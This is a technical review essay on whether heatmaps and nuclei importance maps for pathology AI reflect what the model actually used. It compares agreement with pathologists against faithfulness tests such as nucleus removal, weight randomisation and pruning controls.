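To measure agreement, the team showed three pathologists the selected patches and the model's classification for ten slides from each dataset. The pathologists chose the five most significant concepts for each slide, and the team calculated the share that were also in the model's top five. Two random selections of five would overlap by 5/13 = 0.38 on average for CAMELYON16 and 5/14 = 0.36 for PANDA.

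| Dataset | Model and pathologists | Average | Between pathologists | Average | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON16 | 0.38, 0.55, 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| PANDA | 0.25, 0.45, 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the model's concepts align with those of pathologists. For CAMELYON16, the model's agreement with pathologists was a little less than halfway between chance and the pathologists' agreement with each other. For PANDA, it was no better than chance. The paper doesn't compare the overlaps with random selection, and without that comparison an overlap of 0.36 looks like moderate agreement.

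The concept lists may have lowered some of the scores. The CAMELYON16 list includes both "enlarged nuclei" and "large nuclei", so a pathologist and the model could choose almost the same concept and still count as disagreeing. It also includes "tumor cells", one of the pathologists' most frequent choices, which is a diagnosis rather than evidence for one. Merging near-synonyms and removing diagnostic labels would make the overlap easier to interpret.

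### What a fixed vocabulary leaves out

The five concepts that Jaume and colleagues used leave out architecture, such as whether the myoepithelial layer is intact. A pathologist who considers architecture decisive still has to rank one of the five concepts first, and rescaling then gives that concept a relevance of 1. The prior would look the same if the pathologist considered all five concepts useful. Asking pathologists to rate each concept's importance, with a "none of these" option, would distinguish the two cases.

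Adding architectural terms helps only if the model can detect them. Sun and colleagues included terms such as "cribriform pattern", in which round spaces perforate a mass of tumour cells. Pathologists zoom in and out, but the model processes patches at a single magnification, and some structures are too large for one patch. The team therefore chose concepts that were visible at the scale of the patches.

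Pathologists may also notice features that the list has no term for. Mittmann and colleagues let annotators write a free-text explanation if none of the options fitted, but then replaced each explanation with the nearest term on the list. This made the data usable for training but discarded observations that could have shown what the list was missing. Reporting how often pathologists used the free-text option, and what they wrote, would help others judge whether the list was complete.

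*Artificial intelligence unravels interpretable malignancy grades of prostate cancer on histology images* uses a more open design. Five pathologists sorted groups of images without knowing the risk categories an AI system had assigned to them, then explained their decisions in their own words. The study reports close agreement between their sorting and the AI's categories. Some of their explanations relied on existing terms, such as "dominant Gleason pattern 3". Without the list, pathologists can mention anything they can put into words, but they may still describe a new pattern in familiar categories.

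A network can also use a feature that has no name. If that feature tends to occur with a named concept, such as large nuclei, its importance may be attributed to that concept. Otherwise, the feature won't appear in the results. A completeness score, like the one Farace di Villaforesta and colleagues used for extracted concepts, would give some idea of how much is missing, though the score could still be good because named concepts correlate with unnamed features.

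Finally, the model may link a word on the list to different features than a pathologist would, as the confusion of fat with fibrous tissue showed. Innani and colleagues recommend checking the regions a model associates with a concept against expert annotations, and repeating the check at different institutions. They also call for automated ways to discover new concepts, and for several levels of terms, from broad to specific. Pathologists would agree more often on the broad terms.

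## Why agreement with pathologists does not show what the model used

Overlap and concept scores measure plausibility, because they compare a map with pathologists' marks, expectations or rankings. Researchers sometimes treat a high score as a sign of faithfulness too. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of GNNs, points out that earlier researchers measured similarity to human reasoning and called it explanation accuracy. It argues against that term because an explanation can resemble a person's reasoning without reflecting the model's.

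The argument has four steps:

1. A score can only reflect what goes into its calculation. Besides the map, IoU uses the pathologist's marks, and class separability uses the nuclei's measurements and the class labels.
2. The trained network is not among these inputs, so it can affect the score only through the map.
3. If an explainer produces the same map for two networks that work in different ways, both get the same score.
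4. A score is therefore evidence about a network only if the map would have looked different had the network used different nuclei. This is a claim about the explainer's faithfulness, and it needs a test of its own.

Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, make the same point with a causal diagram. The model and the explainer determine the map. Plausibility depends on the map and the human reference, while faithfulness depends on the map and the model. For a given map, plausibility therefore adds no information about faithfulness.

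Agreement with pathologists can still correlate with faithfulness to the model across many maps. A classifier trained on pathologists' labels may well use the nuclei that pathologists use. If it does, a faithful map of it would also agree with pathologists. But researchers would have to measure that correlation for their own explainer and task.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, measured both overlap with radiologists' tumour outlines and faithfulness to the model on brain scans. They trained a network to tell three types of tumour apart, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They also trained a second version that was rewarded for keeping its Grad-CAM heatmaps consistent when the image was cropped or flipped. In the second version, the share of the heatmap inside the outlines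 rose from 11% to 18%, and the share of images whose brightest heatmap pixel fell inside the outline rose from 27% to 36%. Of three faithfulness measures, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. These changes were no larger than the variation between test groups, so a small real change in either direction is possible. The gain in overlap was clearer, but it did not reliably indicate a gain in faithfulness.

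### Two explainers that ignore the model's reasoning

Suppose someone trains a tumour-cell detector and presents its output as an importance map, scoring each nucleus 1 if the detector classes it as tumour and 0 otherwise. The breast tiles labelled for Hägele and colleagues contained 1,803 cells, 820 of them cancer cells. If the detector correctly classifies 95% of the cancer cells and 95% of the others, it highlights 779 cancer cells and 49 others. Its IoU with the tumour labels is 779/869 = 0.90, and its Dice and AUC are both 0.95. A perfect detector would score 1 on all three.

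This map would be the same whether the classifier was accurate, had random parameters or relied on the background colour. It would also be the same if the classifier classified the tissue as benign. A reference that marks which nuclei mattered to the diagnosis would lower the detector's score, but it would not solve the problem, because one could train another network to predict those marks, much as Ghezloo and colleagues predicted where pathologists look.

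Class separability has a similar weakness. A rule could highlight the largest nuclei when the model predicts "malignant" and the smallest when it predicts "benign", using the model's answer but no information about how the model reached it. Suppose every RoI contains 100 small, 100 medium and 100 large nuclei, and all the predictions are correct. If the rule selects up to 50 nuclei per RoI, it picks only large nuclei in malignant RoIs and only small ones in benign RoIs. With three size bins of width 1, the Wasserstein distance between the classes is 2, the highest possible. Random selection would give both classes the same expected size distribution. The rule therefore separates the classes perfectly by size, although the mix of sizes could not have helped the model tell these RoIs apart.

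The score also rises with the model's accuracy. If the model is right about 90% of the RoIs in each class, a tenth of the malignant RoIs contribute small nuclei and a tenth of the benign RoIs contribute large ones, so the distance falls to 1.6. At 80% accuracy, it is 1.2. Jaume and colleagues saw separability rise with accuracy and concluded that better classification leads to better explanations. The same pattern appears here even though the explanations are equally uninformative at every accuracy.

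Jaume and colleagues take maximum and average separability to show how much the model, together with the explainer, implicitly uses the concepts. The size rule is a counterexample, and it would also pass their check on direction because the highlighted nuclei are larger in malignant tissue. If the rule picked medium-sized nuclei for atypical predictions, it would reproduce the order pathologists expect across all three classes. Someone who knew the pathological prior could also select nuclei by the highest-ranked concepts to raise correlated separability.

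None of the four explainers in their study works like this, since all four calculate importance from the trained GNN. The constructed examples show only that the scores would not reveal an explainer that did work this way. In practice, an explainer may depend partly on the model and partly on the image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) gives the example of edge detectors, which mark sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. Their output can look strikingly similar to that of some explainers, and the edges can coincide with features that seem relevant to the predicted class. The paper warns of confirmation bias and concludes that visual inspection is not enough to tell the two kinds of output apart.

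Medical images have the same problem. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, notes that a heatmap may overlap a lesion because of the image's structure or preprocessing. In tissue images, for example, Graziani and colleagues tested an untrained network whose heatmaps overlapped tumour nuclei almost as much as the trained network's did.

### What high and low agreement can mean

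Whether the model relied on the pathologist's nuclei is one question, and whether the map shows them is another. Together they give four cases:

| | Map shows the pathologist's nuclei | Map does not show them |
|---|---|---|
| **Model relied on them** | High agreement; the map is right about these nuclei | Low agreement; the map misses evidence that the model used |
| **Model did not rely on them** | High agreement; the map hides what the model used | Low agreement; the map may be faithful, or wrong in some other way |

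An agreement score shows which column of this table a map belongs in, but not which row. Innani and colleagues give an example of high agreement from each row. A survival model for glioblastoma, a brain cancer, might base its prediction on a pattern of dead tissue that pathologists already link to a poor outcome, and its heatmap would highlight that pattern. Another heatmap might highlight cribriform glands in a prostate biopsy even though covering those glands leaves the prediction unchanged. A pathologist would probably find both maps convincing, but the second is misleading.

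Low agreement is just as ambiguous. In the brain scans, both networks classified about 95% of pituitary tumours correctly, but only 3% to 5% of the heatmap lay inside the tumour. Earlier research had found that tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from other parts of the image, including anatomy and the choice of slice, so the networks may have used something other than the tumour. Alternatively, they may have used the tumour, and the heatmap was too coarse to show it. Akter and colleagues leave the question open. In any dataset, low agreement could also mean that the model has found valid evidence that pathologists do not yet use.

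How much a high score should change our view of a model depends on the explainer. Suppose 80 out of 100 classifiers rely on tumour nuclei. If an explainer highlights tumour nuclei whatever the classifier relies on, all 100 get high scores, and the chance that a high-scoring classifier relies on tumour nuclei is still 80%. A more faithful explainer might highlight tumour nuclei for 72 of the 80 and for only 2 of the other 20. A high score would then raise the chance to 72/74, or about 97%.

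The table is also a simplification, because a model can use both the pathologist's nuclei and others. Suppose a model relies equally on 50 tumour nuclei and 50 lymphocytes, and the pathologist has marked only the tumour nuclei. A map that shows all 100 has a precision of 0.50, while a map that shows only the tumour nuclei has a precision of 1, even though it omits half of the nuclei the model used.

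### A coloured mark in the corner

Hägele and colleagues created a case in which a faithful map has to differ from the pathologist's judgement. In every patch labelled as cancer, they replaced a 5 by 5 pixel square in the top left corner with a single colour. The colour was close to those of H&E staining, so the square was hardly visible in some patches. It covered 0.06% of a 200 by 200 pixel patch. They then trained a network to separate cancer from healthy tissue.

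The network classified 100% of the test patches correctly, and its LRP heatmaps focused on the mark instead of the cells, as did the average heatmap for the class. On unmarked images of the three cancers, the team's networks had reached weighted F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.95. The perfect result therefore supports the heatmaps, as does the fact that the team had planted the mark. Erasing the mark and checking whether the predictions changed would be a more direct test.

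Test accuracy did not reveal the network's reliance on the mark because the test patches had the mark too. If the network used only the mark, a perfectly faithful heatmap would give every cell a relevance of zero, so all cells would tie and the AUC would be 0.50. The tumour-cell detector's map would still score 0.95. Anyone who chose between the two maps by their agreement with pathologists would therefore choose the detector's, which does not show that the network relied on the mark.

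A nuclei importance map might not reveal the mark, because only nuclei get scores. All the nuclei would have scores near zero. Rescaling the scores within each image, as Jaume and colleagues did to compare explainers, could then make some nuclei bright red because of tiny differences. If those happened to be tumour nuclei, the map would look reasonable. Showing the unscaled scores, or a pixel heatmap beside the nuclei, would reduce this risk.

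A coloured square is artificial, but similar cues can occur by accident. Hägele and colleagues mention folds and tears in the tissue, which can coincide with one class by chance, especially in small datasets. Innani and colleagues add pen marks, staining batches and the colour profiles of scanners.

### The right cells for the wrong reason

Even when a model relies on tumour cells, a map of their locations does not identify the property the model used. Shahamatdar and colleagues (2024) examined this kind of problem in lung cancer in *Deceptive learning in histopathology*, training several networks on 221 whole-slide images from patients with lung adenocarcinoma. One task was to predict whether a tumour had a KRAS or an EGFR mutation, which pathologists cannot normally tell from the tissue's appearance.

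The networks did better than chance by exploiting a correlation between the mutations and the tumour's histological subtype. The team called such strategies deceptive. The networks failed on a harder test set that the team obtained by laser capture microdissection, a technique for cutting selected cells out of tissue. On two other tasks, detecting tumour and identifying the organ where it began, the networks learned reliable strategies.

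For the mutation task, a pathologist would probably agree with a map that highlighted tumour cells. The map could also correctly show which cells the network used, since the subtype is visible in them. But neither the pathologist's agreement nor the map's accuracy would show that the network had learned to recognise the mutation itself.

The Pathologist, a trade magazine, reported similar findings in 2026 for models that predict molecular features from tissue images. Models for microsatellite instability, a molecular feature of some colorectal cancers, performed worse when researchers tested them within groups of patients who shared other linked features. Simple models that used only the grade assigned by a pathologist sometimes performed almost as well as the complex ones. The image models may have recognised the appearance of high-grade tumours in general.

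Breast subtyping is less affected by this problem because pathologists define the classes by appearance. But a model could still highlight the correct nuclei because of their staining when a pathologist would have judged their shape. Concept scores don't show which feature the model used either, because if the highlighted nuclei are both larger and darker than the rest, separability will be high for size even if the model responded only to darkness.

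### Should plausibility count at all?

Jin and colleagues recommend against using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explainers. They cite a review in which 68 of 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation used plausibility, making it the most common criterion. They attribute its popularity to treating explanation like prediction. Human labels are a sensible reference for a model that should imitate human answers, but an explainer is correct when it describes the model's own decision process, which may differ from a person's.

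They are mainly concerned about misleading explanations, meaning plausible explanations of wrong predictions. This applies even when explainers are reasonably faithful, as they assume for most of their argument. They support the concern with two analyses of brain tumour grading.

In the first, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 MRI scans, initially alone and then with a model's prediction and a heatmap. They rated from 0 to 10 how closely the heatmap matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 decisions that agreed with the model and 3.82 for the 95 that did not. Jin and colleagues conclude that plausible explanations make doctors more likely to accept a prediction. But surgeons may also have rated a heatmap more generously because they already agreed with the model.

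The second analysis compared 16 explainers on 370 test results from five similar networks. Explainers with higher average plausibility also produced a larger percentage of misleading explanations. This follows partly from the definition, because the networks made the same mistakes whichever explainer was used, and an explainer with more plausible maps overall would tend to have more plausible maps for those mistakes too. The explainers also differed in faithfulness, which Jin and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The five explainers with similarly high faithfulness showed the same tendency, but they were too few for a statistical test.

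By contrast, Jaume and colleagues call fidelity, the most popular quantitative measure of explainers, "not satisfactory" because some explainers achieve it by design and because users need results in terms they understand. *Beyond Occlusion* (2025), a study of prostate cancer, also states that faithfulness is typically not enough for clinical practice, because pathologists expect the highlighted features to resemble the structure they are looking for.

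The first reason applies only to GNNExplainer. The other three explainers do not ensure that the predicted class stays the same, so checking whether it does could still reveal faults in them. Keeping the class is also a weak requirement, because many different selections of nuclei may meet it. Agreement with pathologists is not a substitute for a test of faithfulness, so the sensible response is to use a more demanding test.

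The second reason is sound, but it supports using familiar terms as well as testing faithfulness, not instead of it. Telling a pathologist that the important nuclei are large and irregular is useful only if the model relied on those nuclei.

Innani and colleagues distinguish two properties of an explanation. Causal validity means that the highlighted features influence the model's prediction, which researchers test by changing those features. Causability means that the explanation helps a pathologist understand what caused the output in a useful, clinically meaningful way, which experts have to judge. An explanation can have one property without the other. For example, if a model uses the edge of the slide, a heatmap of that edge has causal validity but no causability. Innani and colleagues hold that clinical trust requires both properties.

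Causability requires more than overlap, because a map could match a pathologist's marks perfectly and still leave the pathologist unsure why those nuclei led to the prediction. Causal validity concerns only what causes the model's output, not what causes the disease.

Requiring both properties is the most convincing position. Unlike Jaume and colleagues' scores, it would reject the tumour-cell detector, and it keeps the pathologist's judgement as a criterion, which Jin and colleagues would remove. Causal validity should come first, because a pathologist's opinion of an unfaithful map has no bearing on the model. Whether every clinical tool needs an explanation is a separate question. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that recommended explainability for AI-based biomarkers but did not consider it essential.

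### What agreement is still good for

Once researchers have good evidence that a map is faithful, high agreement with pathologists suggests that the model uses the same cells they do. If agreement is low, the model may have a fault.

Hägele and colleagues used disagreement in this way when they trained a melanoma classifier without images of necrosis. This dead tissue is common in tumours but does not help to identify cancer cells, so someone preparing the training data might well leave it out. On five test tiles, the heatmaps gave positive relevance for cancer to half of the necrotic areas that a pathologist had outlined. A network trained with necrosis did not mistake these areas for cancer. The comparison revealed the error and suggested adding necrosis to the training data to correct it. The lymphocytes that lowered the AUC for melanoma are a less certain example, because the scoring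 method could also have lowered it.

Finding faults this way depends on explainers that respond to those faults, and many do not. Jin and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which only two of six explainers were highly sensitive to a misleading signal the researchers knew was there. Someone who knows the tissue also needs to interpret any disagreement, since an unexpected cell type may be a shortcut or a real discovery.

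Plausibility can also guide training. Jin and colleagues expect that if researchers keep the explainer fixed and train the model to produce more plausible maps, the model will learn features more like those people use. They stress that this would improve the model, not the explainer. Given the mixed results on brain scans, researchers would still need to check that the model's reasoning had changed and not just its maps.

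Maps can also help pathologists decide when to trust a prediction, but only if they are more plausible for correct predictions than for wrong ones. Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases and a pathologist in 80%, with independent errors. If the pathologist accepts 70% of the model's predictions regardless of whether they are correct, the pair is right in 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87% of cases, which is worse than the model alone. If plausible maps lead the pathologist to accept 90% of the correct predictions but only 30% of the wrong ones, the pair is right in 93.8%. Jin and colleagues prove that when the user either accepts the model's answer or relies on their own, the pair cannot outperform the better of the two if plausibility is unrelated to correctness.

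Evidence is mixed on whether explanations are more plausible when the model's predictions are correct. In the myeloma study by Gao and colleagues, pathologists found the evidence for correct predictions more convincing. Earlier research by Jin and colleagues found no significant difference in plausibility between correct and incorrect predictions in two medical imaging tasks, and only low to moderate correlations, around 0.3 to 0.4, between plausibility and the quality of predictions for brain tumours. Researchers who collect pathologists' marks for breast tissue could test this by reporting overlap separately for correctly and incorrectly classified RoIs.

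## Testing whether the model relied on the highlighted nuclei

Testing whether a map is faithful has to involve the model itself. Researchers usually alter the nuclei that the map highlights, run the model again and measure how much its output changes.

### Removing nuclei, keeping nuclei and random controls

Suppose a model classifies an RoI with ten nuclei as malignant with a probability of 0.9. Researchers remove the nuclei two at a time and record the probability after each step. They repeat this in three different orders:

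| Nuclei removed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Least important first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.70 |

In a removal test, researchers remove only the highlighted nuclei. In this example, removing the two most important nuclei lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.4, while removing two random ones lowers it to 0.8. In a keep-only test, researchers remove everything except the highlighted nuclei. Keeping the two most important nuclei gives a probability of 0.6, while keeping two random ones gives 0.3. Researchers who study graph networks call the drop in the removal test Fid+ (0.5 for this map) and the drop in the keep-only test Fid− (0.3), as *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) explains. A faithful map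 should have a high Fid+ and a low Fid−.

Both values depend on how many nuclei the researchers remove. A deletion curve avoids choosing one number by plotting the probability after every step. Its average height is

$$A_\pi = \frac{1}{M+1}\sum_{m=0}^{M} f(X_m^\pi)$$

where $M$ is the number of steps, $X_m^\pi$ is the set of nuclei left after $m$ steps in the order $\pi$, and $f$ is the model's output for the class it originally predicted. The average should be low when the most important nuclei go first and high when the least important go first. The difference between the two, called the symmetric relevance gain, is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 here. For random scores it would be about 0.

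To plot an insertion curve, researchers start with no nuclei and restore the most important ones first. In this example, the curve uses the same sets of nuclei as the bottom row, in reverse order, so its average is also 0.70. For images, researchers often start from a blurred copy instead, and the two averages can then differ.

The random order is an essential control because removing almost anything can disturb a model. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) used gradients to score edges for eight graph-learning methods on eight datasets. The scores consistently outperformed random edge removal for only a few of the methods. For cell graphs, the random nuclei should be similar to the highlighted ones in number and clustering, because removing 50 neighbouring nuclei leaves a hole in the graph and changes its structure much more than removing 50 scattered ones.

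### Randomising the model's weights

Another test changes the model instead of the tissue. Researchers compute a map, replace the network's trained weights with random numbers, compute a second map for the same RoI and class, and compare the two, for example with a rank correlation over the nuclei. If the correlation is close to 1, as it would be for the tumour-cell detector's map, the map hardly depends on what the network learned. In a variant, researchers train a network on shuffled labels instead of randomising its weights. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* notes that in earlier tests of both kinds, some explainers responded to neither change.

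A low correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation is weaker evidence, because random scores would also produce one. Researchers should also run the explainer several times on the trained network. Sharp-LIME's repeated runs correlated at 0.18, so a similar value after randomisation wouldn't show whether the map depends on the weights. Weight randomisation can show that a map doesn't depend on the model, but it can't confirm that the highlighted nuclei are the right ones.

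### The 2020 pruning experiment

Jaume and colleagues used a keep-only test in their first study of cell graphs, which covered 2,080 RoIs from 106 slides. They trained networks to distinguish two classes (benign and malignant), three classes (with atypical added) or five classes (normal, benign, atypical, DCIS and invasive). They then pruned each graph with their version of GNNExplainer. As a control, they pruned the same graphs at random, leaving the same number of nuclei and edges as GNNExplainer had.

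They measured the result with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. It is 0 for a probability of 100%, 0.69 for 50% and 2.30 for 10%.

| | Two classes | Three classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclei removed | 94.6% | 88.5% | 76.9% |
| Cross-entropy, full graph | 0.21 | 0.72 | 1.21 |
| Cross-entropy, pruned by the explainer | 0.16 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
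| Cross-entropy, pruned at random | 1.61 | 1.20 | 3.55 |

The explainer removed most of the nuclei with little effect on the average cross-entropy, while random pruning raised it considerably. Jaume and colleagues concluded that random pruning removes relevant nuclei.

The results for individual classes suggest an additional cause. With two classes, random pruning gave a cross-entropy of 0.02 for benign RoIs and 3.14 for malignant ones, because the network frequently classified the pruned graphs as benign. With three classes, it tended to classify them as atypical, and the cross-entropy for atypical RoIs was 0.38 after random pruning, compared with 2.05 for the full graphs. Removing nuclei at random can't add evidence of atypia, so the network seems to have defaulted to one class when graphs were sparse. Part of the drop in performance would then come from the sparseness itself rather than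 the loss of particular nuclei.

Cross-entropy also compares the output with the pathologists' label, but a test of faithfulness should compare it with the model's original output. If the network misclassifies an RoI, a faithful selection of nuclei should reproduce the mistake and keep the cross-entropy high. The fall from 0.21 to 0.16 with two classes therefore doesn't indicate greater faithfulness.

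For DCIS in the five-class task, the explainer's pruning changed no predicted class, but it changed the probabilities enough to raise the cross-entropy from 0.72 to 2.57. When the model classifies an RoI correctly, it must assign the true class a probability of at least 20%, which limits the cross-entropy for that RoI to 1.61. The misclassified RoIs must therefore have had much higher values.

### Why GNNExplainer has an advantage

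GNNExplainer searches for nuclei that preserve the prediction, so a test that keeps only the highlighted nuclei measures how well it achieved its own objective. Random pruning selects nuclei only once, whereas GNNExplainer takes up to 1,000 steps, each guided by the network's response. If only 1% of random selections of a given size preserved the class, a single selection would nearly always fail, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 selections would be over 99.99%.

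A fairer control would give random selection as many attempts as GNNExplainer and keep the best result. Researchers could also use a removal test, which GNNExplainer does not directly optimise, or remove nuclei in a way it never used during its search. GNNExplainer came first when Abdous et al. removed nuclei in order of importance, so its objective may not account for its whole lead. The advantage from that objective is still large enough that a keep-only test alone is poor evidence for ranking it above GraphGrad-CAM or GraphLRP.

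### Covering nuclei in the image

*Cellular-Communication-Level Interpretability for Pathology Foundation Models via Graph Distillation on Microenvironment* introduces Graph-Interpreter, which takes its importance scores from a small graph network that imitates a foundation model. To test whether the scores also applied to the foundation model itself, the team covered the nuclei with the highest attention in the image, using outlines from the segmentation software, and ran the foundation model again. They compared its output before and after with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. They did the same for the nuclei with the lowest attention and for random nuclei.

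Covering the highest-ranked nuclei consistently caused the largest drop in similarity for all three foundation models (Phikon v2, UNI v2 and Virchow2). This is better evidence than attention scores alone because the test uses the model that the map is meant to explain.

However, the controls matched the percentage of nuclei covered, but not the area. If the highest-ranked nuclei average 60 square micrometres and random ones 40, covering 20 of each hides 1,200 square micrometres versus 800. Large tumour nuclei could cause a bigger drop just because they take up more of the image. The test also measures a change in the model's general description of the tissue, which may include features that don't affect the diagnosis.

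### A benchmark for slide heatmaps

Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) ran removal tests on a much larger scale in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*. They studied models that divide a slide into patches and combine the patches into one prediction. Ten datasets, two foundation models and three designs for combining patches gave 60 settings, which covered classification, regression and survival prediction. For each slide, they ranked the patches by importance, divided them into 100 groups and removed one group at a time, starting once from the most important and once from the least important. They then calculated the symmetric relevance gain.

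They then ranked six explainers and a random baseline from 1 (best) to 7 (worst) on every slide. "Single", which scores each patch by the model's prediction for that patch alone, averaged 1.8. LRP averaged 2.1, and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a reference input and the real one, averaged 2.8. Attention and two simpler gradient methods averaged between 4.4 and 5.9. Attention was often hardly better than random, although it was more competitive in classification than in the other tasks.

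Single's lead calls for the same caution as GNNExplainer's, because Single gets its scores by running the model on reduced sets of patches, much as the test does. LRP does not have this advantage but was still the best method for the transformer-based models, so the case against attention does not depend on Single's results.

*Explainable AI for Computational Pathology Identifies Model Limitations and Tissue Biomarkers* removed and added patches in slides with breast cancer metastases and similarly found that attention maps often highlighted regions that did not directly influence the prediction. The experiments also showed that the models could miss small tumours and that tissue without tumour could cause wrong predictions.

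These results concern patches, but they are a reason to test attention maps of single cells too. In the myeloma study by Gao and colleagues, pathologists gave high ratings to cells selected by attention. A removal test could show whether the model's predictions depended on those cells.

### Do the most faithful maps agree best with pathologists?

Comparing the two properties directly requires scoring the same maps for both. *Beyond Occlusion* did this for a network that detects prostate cancer, using 87 biopsies from ten patients. It compared five explainers: LRP, three relatives of Grad-CAM (CAM, Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM), and occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records the change in output.

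To measure faithfulness, the researchers removed the 10% to 50% of pixels ranked most important, using a method called ROAD (Remove and Debias). ROAD fills the gaps with values estimated from the surrounding pixels, so that the model can infer less from the shape of the removed region. To measure agreement, they calculated how much of each map's total importance lay inside the pathologists' outlines.

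| Explainer | Faithfulness | Agreement with outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | In the leading group | In the leading pair |
| HiResCAM | In the leading group, but behind CAM and Grad-CAM++ when more pixels were removed | In the leading pair |
| CAM | In the leading group | Behind the leading pair, but level with Grad-CAM++ for the most important regions |
| Occlusion | Fourth | Initially below LRP |
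| LRP | Last | Initially above occlusion |

The two rankings only partly agree. Grad-CAM++ does well in both, but CAM and HiResCAM swap positions, as do occlusion and LRP over part of the range. The published curves have no margins of error, and ten patients are too few to tell whether small differences are real.

The team also tested usefulness by measuring how closely each map resembled the occlusion map, because an earlier study had found that occlusion highlighted patterns pathologists recognise. But occlusion was among the less faithful explainers in the team's own test, so a map scores well on this measure by resembling one with known weaknesses. Finally, the team asked one pathologist to compare CAM and HiResCAM. He found that both detected the known cancer patterns, but HiResCAM produced many more false positives. The team still chose HiResCAM based on all the results together, though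 weighting them differently could have favoured CAM.

*Explaining Visual-Language Foundation Models for Histopathology* (2026) used an explainer called P-IBISA to produce maps for CONCH, PathGen and MUSK, three models that compare tissue images with text, on patches of lung and breast cancer. It scored both the maps and experts' tissue masks for faithfulness, using a measure based on increases in the model's confidence. The maps consistently scored higher than the masks, but their Dice overlap with the masks was low.

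This study tests only one explainer, so it can't show whether two rankings of explainers match. It does show that the regions experts mark don't necessarily influence the model most. The team suggests that the models rely on features that do not fully correspond to tissue regions people can interpret. The overlap may also be low because the maps and masks differ in size. If a map covers 10% of a patch and the mask covers 80%, the Dice score cannot exceed about 0.22, even if the whole map lies inside the mask. If P-IBISA selects regions by their effect on confidence, it has an advantage over the experts on this test, similar to GNNExplainer's advantage over random pruning.

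The brain scans studied by Akter and colleagues show how hard a mismatch can be to interpret. For pituitary tumours, the original network's heatmap lay almost entirely outside the tumour. The deletion curve had an average height of 0.07, against 0.36 overall, which looks like excellent faithfulness, but the insertion curve averaged only 0.43, against 0.73 overall, which looks poor. The network may rely on areas outside the tumour to recognise this type. Alternatively, it may rarely predict "pituitary" for any damaged image, which would lower both curves whatever the map highlighted. Deleting random regions would help decide between these explanations, because it would also produce a low curve in the second case.

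In a related comparison, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues trained models to predict the total activity of a gene in an area of breast tissue, then compared the heatmaps with laboratory measurements of the gene's activity at each point. For the gene FASN, Single, LRP and integrated gradients had correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 on three of the four slides. Attention had lower correlations for both genes tested, in line with its poor results in the removal tests. A match is more likely here than with pathologists' marks, because the models had learned to predict the same quantity used as the reference.

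None of these studies scored nuclei importance maps against nuclei that pathologists had marked, so it is still unknown whether the most faithful map for breast subtyping is also the most plausible.

### Removing nuclei creates unnatural tissue

When nuclei are removed, a model may respond to the damage this causes as well as to their absence. Sharp-LIME, for example, leaves black holes in the image. In a cell graph, researchers can blank a nucleus's features or delete the nucleus, and the choice affects the result. Suppose a model computes a malignant logit by averaging one number per nucleus. If four tumour nuclei have the value 3 and six stromal nuclei have −1, the logit is 0.6. In a test that keeps only the tumour nuclei, deleting the stromal nuclei gives a logit of 3, while setting their values to zero gives 1.2.

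Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that slide models avoid this problem because they accept any number of patches, so patches can be left out. This is convincing at the start of the curve, where a slide without its tumour patches resembles a slide of healthy tissue, but less so near the end, when 1% of the patches remain. Cell graphs add a further difficulty because deleting a nucleus also changes the information its neighbours receive.

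Researchers have tried several remedies for graphs:

- *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) shuffles features between nodes of the same graph and averages the output over ten shuffles. The features stay realistic, but in an RoI where 80% of the nuclei are tumour, a removed tumour nucleus would usually receive the features of another one.
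- *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) samples many graphs that contain the explanation along with varying other parts, and counts how often the class stays the same. If 18 of 20 such graphs keep the class, sufficiency is 0.90. These graphs are closer to real ones than the explanation alone.
- Some researchers retrain the model on the reduced graphs, as *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* describes. The model then knows such graphs, but it is no longer the model that the map explains. It might learn to use lymphocytes that the original had ignored.

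*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports fidelity scores but relies mainly on agreement with human annotations, because removing parts of a graph makes the scores unstable. Slightly adapting the classifier reduced the problem, which supports this diagnosis. However, relying on annotations works only if they are known to mark what the model uses. Pathologists' marks are not known to do this, so using them to score nuclei importance maps would replace an imperfect test of faithfulness with a test of plausibility.

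### How the replacement changes the ranking

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* measured the effect of different replacements on 116 breast MRI samples. The team covered the most important parts of each scan first, in steps of 5%, and averaged the model's confidence over the curve. They used black, white, the lowest intensity in the scan, or attention masking, which excludes a part from the network's calculations without painting over it. Lower values mean greater faithfulness:

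| Explainer | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

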